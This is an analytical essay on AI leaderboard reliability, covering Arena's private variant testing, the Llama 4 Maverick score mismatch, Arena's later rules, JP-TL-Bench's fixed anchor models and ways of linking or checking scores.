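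Arena also assumes that the variant its voters like best is the best model for other people. Repeated testing makes that assumption more doubtful, because developers learn a little more about what wins votes with each round.

### Llama 4 Maverick

Meta released Llama 4 Maverick on 5 April 2025 and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1,417 on Arena. This put it second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 150 points above Meta's previous best model. It was fifth once Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Singh and colleagues do not name Meta in the abstract of the NeurIPS version of their paper, but they describe a developer that tested 27 private variants before one model went public in second place.

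The experimental version differed from the model that people could download. Meta had noted in its release materials that it had optimised the Arena version for conversation, but many readers thought the score was the public model's. Arena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's battles, in which its answers were often long, chatty and full of emojis. It said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and it added the downloadable version to the site. By 11 April that version ranked 32nd, more than 100 points below the experimental one.

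Luck in picking the best of 27 variants can't explain a gap of that size. If all 27 had been equally good and had received only 1,000 votes each, the luckiest would have been rated about 22 points too high. Voters must really have preferred the experimental version, so new votes on it wouldn't have corrected the gap.

The score was misleading because it belonged to a different model from the one Meta released. The episode therefore shows that developers can adapt a model to Arena's voters very effectively, but it is little evidence of what they gain by choosing among near-identical variants. It also weakens Arena's claim that any large gain must come from a substantial improvement to the model, because the experimental version had improved by Arena's measure, yet Meta evidently didn't consider it the right version for developers to download.

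### The rules since then

Until spring 2025, Arena published the score of a privately tested model once it had 2,000 votes, including those from the private test, so a model could enter the leaderboard without any votes cast after its release. In its reply to the audit that spring, Arena announced that if a developer had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model received 2,000 more votes after release.

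Arena's current policy uses the label "preliminary" and applies it no matter how many variants the developer tried. This closes an obvious gap, because publishing the highest-scoring of ten identical variants already adds about 10 points by luck. But the policy replaces the threshold of 2,000 votes with "enough fresh votes", so readers can't tell when Arena will remove the label.

Arena also doesn't specify whether the private votes stay in the calculation after that. If they do, a model with 3,000 private votes would have a score that still includes 60% of the luck from its private test when the label is removed after 2,000 fresh votes. Arena could remove all of that luck by calculating the public score from fresh votes only, which wouldn't require developers to reveal anything about their unreleased models.

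Other rules address the mismatch in the Llama 4 episode. A company can get a score on the leaderboard shortly before its model is generally available if visitors can already use the model on Arena. It must then meet several conditions:

- It announces publicly that the model will be available within two weeks of the score's release.
- It confirms in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it intends to release.
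- It gives Arena access to the model for at least 30 days.

If Arena finds that the released model differs from the one it tested, it removes the model from the leaderboard until it can retest it. A company that launches its model through an API (a service that lets other software use the model) must also keep it available for at least 30 days. These rules would have prevented Meta from presenting the experimental Maverick's score as the public model's. They rely partly on companies being truthful, though new votes on the public version would probably reveal a large difference.

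The rules still allow best-of-N selection. Companies may test several variants "subject to our system's constraints", with no stated limit, and may withdraw an unreleased model at any time. Arena shares an unreleased model's results only with its developer, and the policy doesn't require either of them to disclose how many variants were tested or how they scored. Once Arena starts testing a public model, however, it won't stop the test and will publish the result, even if the model does badly.

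Singh and colleagues recommended that Arena permanently publish every private score and limit the number of variants each developer can test, for example to three at a time. With three identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the highest-rated would be about 5 points too high. To keep the gain that low, the limit would have to cover all the variants tested for a release, because a developer could otherwise test three one month and another three the next.

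Publishing every score would let readers see how all the tested variants performed, but it would also expose unfinished products, and some developers might stop testing on Arena. A less intrusive rule would disclose only the number of variants and how many votes each received. Readers could then calculate the most that luck was likely to have added to the published score, but they still couldn't tell how far the developer had adapted the model to Arena's voters.

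Arena also has a commercial reason to keep private testing attractive. In September 2025 the company began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses, and in January 2026 it reported that this business had reached an annual rate of more than $30 million. Some of its customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. Payment could affect a company's score without affecting any votes, because the number of variants a company can test affects its expected score. Arena doesn't explain in its leaderboard policy how it divides limited testing capacity between developers, or whether paying customers get more of it.

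## Rating against a fixed set of opponents

Adding new models or near-copies of existing ones, or retiring old ones, can change a model's Arena score because Arena recalculates all the scores together. A leaderboard can prevent this by choosing a fixed set of opponents, storing their results against each other and rating each new model only against that set.

Lin and Lensenmayer (2026) describe a benchmark that works this way in *JP-TL-Bench*. Their company, Shisa.AI, trains models that translate between Japanese and English and needed an affordable way to compare hundreds of versions during training. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picks the better of two translations.

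### One fit per candidate

The opponents are 20 anchor models. Lin and Lensenmayer picked them by hand from nearly 200 models so that their win rates would be spread roughly evenly, from 2.5% for a small model called TinySwallow to 96% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A new model, or candidate, gets its score in four steps:

1. The candidate translates the benchmark's 70 texts, which the anchors have already translated.
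2. The judge compares each translation with all 20 anchor translations of the same text, which makes 1,400 judgments.
3. A Bradley-Terry fit combines these with about 14,000 stored judgments between anchors.
4. A formula turns the candidate's fitted strength into a score from 0 to 10.

The formula is

score = 10 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m))),

where θ is the natural logarithm of the candidate's strength and m is the average θ of the 21 models in the fit. A model of average strength scores 5. One unit of θ is about 174 Elo points, so the anchors cover a range of about 1,850 points.

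A run costs about $6.59 and takes 10 to 30 minutes. Scoring 200 candidates against a fixed set of opponents takes 280,000 judgments, while comparing every pair of candidates would take almost 1.4 million.

Suppose Shisa.AI scores model A in January and model D in March. A's score is fitted to the stored anchor judgments and A's own 1,400 judgments. D's results go into a separate fit, so they don't change A's score. Unlike an Arena score, A's score stays the same even if the Bradley-Terry model describes the judge's preferences badly.

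The anchors' strengths can still shift a little between fits, because each fit estimates them again with the candidate's results included. The candidate supplies 70 of each anchor's 1,400 judgments, or 5%, so two candidates are scored on very slightly different scales. Holding the anchors at their stored strengths would remove the difference.

### What the checks cover

Adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. This follows from how the scores are calculated, so Lin and Lensenmayer didn't need to test it. They instead tested whether JP-TL-Bench can tell good translations apart, comparing it with COMET, a family of neural networks that grade translations. The six best anchors score between 8.8 and 9.9 on JP-TL-Bench, but one version of COMET puts them all between 0.87 and 0.89, and another between 0.66 and 0.68.

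The formula for the score partly determines how widely scores spread, so a wider spread doesn't prove that the measurement is better. The win rates are stronger evidence because they range from 73% to 96% for the same six models. Lin and Lensenmayer also report that bilingual native speakers rated a subset of the translations much as the judge did, but give no figures.

None of their checks repeats a run or swaps some anchors for others. A repeat would be useful because they give one anchor, a Swallow model with 8 billion parameters, two different scores for translation into English, 5.96 and 6.69. The scores differ by about 55 points on the Elo scale, though both use the same version of the benchmark. A second run with fresh translations might explain this, but they don't mention the discrepancy.

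### The anchors still shape the score

Freezing the pool keeps its effect on ratings constant but doesn't remove it. In the example where A, B and C were evenly matched, adding D, which beat A 76% of the time, left A 46 points below B. If B, C and D are the frozen anchors, A stays 46 points below B for as long as the set is used. Replacing D with another evenly matched model would put A level with B.

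Real anchors, too, are better at some tasks than others. Llama 3.1 8B scores 4.52 for translation into English but only 1.40 for translation into Japanese. Lin and Lensenmayer sensibly favoured reasonably balanced anchors, but other sensible choices would have given some candidates different scores.

The judge is fixed, like the opponents. Gemini 2.5 Flash is both the judge and an anchor, and AI judges tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. But human reviewers also preferred the Gemini translations in spot checks, so the high ranks of Google's models may well be deserved.

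With a fixed set, developers can also keep adjusting a model until it does well on the same 70 texts against the same 20 opponents. Even without deliberate tuning, a company that tests 50 equally good versions and keeps the highest-scoring one would overrate it by about 30 Elo points through luck alone.

### When the anchors are too weak

When a candidate beats nearly every anchor nearly every time, the results give little information about exactly how strong it is. The anchors' published scores can be used to calculate how quickly the rating loses precision as the candidate gets stronger. The margins below assume that the anchors' strengths are known and that the 1,400 judgments are independent.

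| Candidate's true strength | Expected win rate | Expected losses | 95% margin in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal to the average anchor | 49% | 711 | ±27 |
| Equal to the best anchor | 94% | 88 | ±44 |
| 200 points above the best anchor | 97% | 37 | ±61 |
| 400 points above | 99% | 13 | ±97 |
| 800 points above | 99.9% | 1 | – |

A candidate 800 points above the best anchor would have about a one-in-four chance of winning all 1,400 judgments, and the fit would then have no finite rating for it. The real margins of error are wider than those in the table, because one clumsy translation can lose to several anchors at once.

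Gemini 3 Flash has win rates of 97.3% into Japanese and 97.4% into English, which already put it near the third row. It and Gemini 3 Pro both score 9.99 for translation into Japanese, where they lost about 18 and 17 of roughly 680 judgments. The 0-to-10 scale makes the problem harder to see. Scores that round to 9.99 span about 200 Elo points, while a difference of 0.01 in the middle of the scale is less than one Elo point.

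### Linking one version to the next

Stronger anchors would restore the precision, but new scores would no longer be comparable with old ones. If Shisa.AI replaced the four weakest anchors with four as strong as Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average strength of the models in a fit would rise by about 300 Elo points, and the same candidate that used to score 5.0 would score 1.5.

Lin and Lensenmayer number the versions of their anchor sets to warn users when scores may not be comparable. A patch version corrects errors and keeps the same anchors, so scores stay comparable. A minor version may change some anchors while keeping the scale roughly the same, and a major version starts a new scale. They write that comparisons across versions need "explicit calibration" but don't provide a method.

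Exam boards face the same problem when they replace the questions in a test. A common solution is to carry some old questions over into the new test and use them to line up the two scales. Anchors can serve the same purpose. If m anchors appear in both versions, the shift to add to every new strength is

(1/m) × Σ (old strength − new strength), summed over the m shared anchors.

The calculation has to use the fitted strengths, because the 0-to-10 scores squeeze the gaps at both ends.

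The shift is uncertain because chance, and matchups that the Bradley-Terry model can't represent, will move some shared anchors' ratings more than others. If these differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, five shared anchors give the shift a standard error of 20 / √5, or about 9 points. When each version links only to the one before, the errors accumulate. If they are independent, the standard error of the total shift grows with the square root of the number of links.

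| Links in the chain | 5 shared anchors | 10 shared anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 points | 6 points |
| 4 | 18 points | 13 points |
| 9 | 27 points | 19 points |

Errors add up faster when they all go in the same direction. A bias of 5 points per link becomes 20 points after four links, no matter how many anchors the versions share.

Keeping a few anchors in every version would link each version directly to the first, without a chain. But those anchors would become weaker relative to the candidates, so results against them would be less informative about the models readers care about most. A mix of permanent and overlapping anchors seems the best compromise, since the permanent ones would make it possible to check whether the chain had drifted.

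Changing the judge would cause more trouble than changing the anchors, because it could also widen or narrow the rating gaps between models. To measure this effect, the new judge could repeat all 14,000 anchor comparisons using the stored translations, which would cost about $66 at the prices Lin and Lensenmayer quote.

### Human voters don't stay the same

Arena could choose 20 models as fixed opponents and keep the existing votes between them. A new model would still need new votes, cast by that month's visitors on their own prompts. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Prompt-to-Leaderboard*, prompts in arena data almost never recur across pairs of models, so there is no shared set of prompts on which to compare a new model's answers with the fixed opponents' old ones.

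Even with fixed prompts and answers, different people would vote differently. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares ratings of six models by experts and by a crowd. Changing the voters moved the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. The ranking happened to stay the same, but when the researchers resampled the prompts, at least one model changed places 28% of the time. They calculate that two models less than about 4.3 percentage points apart have at least a 5% chance of swapping places. Near a win rate of 50%, that gap is about 30 Elo points, and many of Arena's leaders are closer together than that.

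Fixing one model's score doesn't keep the others stable either. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* confirms that the company held Mixtral-8x7B at 1114 each time it calculated the leaderboard, yet other models' scores moved during the spring and summer of 2025. One cause was a site redesign that let visitors continue a conversation after voting, with two new models that received the winning answer as context. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Counting them lowered every Gemini model's score and clearly raised the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick.

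A leaderboard could instead replace its voters with a fixed reward model, an AI system that predicts which answer people will prefer. Arena launched AutoEvals, which rank models using reward models built from millions of votes, on 30 July 2026, according to its *Product Changelog*. If Arena kept one reward model unchanged and stored a set of anchor answers, it could score new models much as JP-TL-Bench does. The scores would then reflect the preferences of past voters, and any errors the reward model makes in predicting those preferences would also become permanent.

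### What a live leaderboard can publish instead

Scores on a leaderboard with an open pool aren't guaranteed to be stable, but the operator can publish enough information for readers to judge how much a score depends on the pool. The table compares Arena with SEAL Showdown, Scale AI's leaderboard, which is also based on human votes. The entries for SEAL Showdown describe its leaderboard page in March 2026.

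| Information | Arena | SEAL Showdown |
|---|---|---|
| Win matrix | Not on the overview page of October 2025, but readers can calculate one from released votes | No |
| Date and members of the pool | Dated leaderboards and lists of added and retired models, but not every opponent | 26 models, without a date |
| Past scores under the current method | Promised only for two measures of AI agents | No |
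| Scores without one developer's models | No | No |

A win matrix shows how each pair of models did against each other, regardless of which other models were in the pool. Arena published one with its 2024 paper. LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* of October 2025 gave scores, vote counts and ranks by category instead. With its *Deep Dive*, LMArena released 140,000 battles with both models' names and the result, so anyone can calculate a win matrix for spring and summer 2025.

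SEAL Showdown has fewer votes than Arena, but a matrix of pairwise win rates would be more precise there. If SEAL Showdown counts each battle once for each of the two models, its listed totals come to about 167,000 battles, or more than 500 per pair. The margin of error for an average pair would be about 4 percentage points, compared with about 10 on Arena if Arena's votes were spread evenly across pairs.

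Arena has released all its leaderboards since May 2023, with their publication dates. This record doesn't fully describe the pool because battles against unlisted models also count. Arena could make the record more complete without naming those models by publishing their number and share of the votes with each update.

The released history contains the scores as Arena published them at the time. The average of the top five text models rises from a little over 1,000 to nearly 1,500, but Arena changed its method several times over that period. To separate the effects of those changes from the effects of new models and votes, Arena could apply its current method to the votes available on each past date, with the same reference point throughout. When Arena redefined two measures on its leaderboard of AI agents in September and October 2026, it promised to publish past scores under the new definitions.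 The changelog contains no such promise for scores based on votes.

A leave-one-developer-out check would measure how much each company's models affect the scores of other models. For each developer in turn, the leaderboard would remove all of that developer's models and their battles, refit the scores to the remaining votes and report how far each score moved. To measure how a company's other models affect the score of one of its own, the leaderboard would keep that model and remove only the others. The basic check would take 42 extra fits for the 42 developers in Singh and colleagues' audit.

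*DashArena* (2026) uses an AI judge to compare eight models that build data dashboards. It fitted the scores again with one topic removed at a time. No model moved by more than two places, and at most two of the 28 pairs of models changed order. The same method could test the effect of opponents by removing one developer's models at a time instead of one topic's prompts.

The check is worth running on human votes. Bakshi and colleagues found no sign that Arena's sampling of models around their launch causes the unusually decisive votes between versions of the same model, so better sampling probably wouldn't remove the effect.

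The check would be especially informative for SEAL Showdown, where ten of the 26 models in March 2026 were versions of Claude. Suppose a model wins 45% of its battles against each of those ten, and all other pairs are evenly matched. If every pair has equal weight, the model would be rated about 13 points below the other 15, and removing the Claude models would close that gap. In a pool of 427 models, the same ten opponents would lower its rating by less than one point. Removing battles also adds noise, so the leaderboard should report a margin of error for each change in rating.
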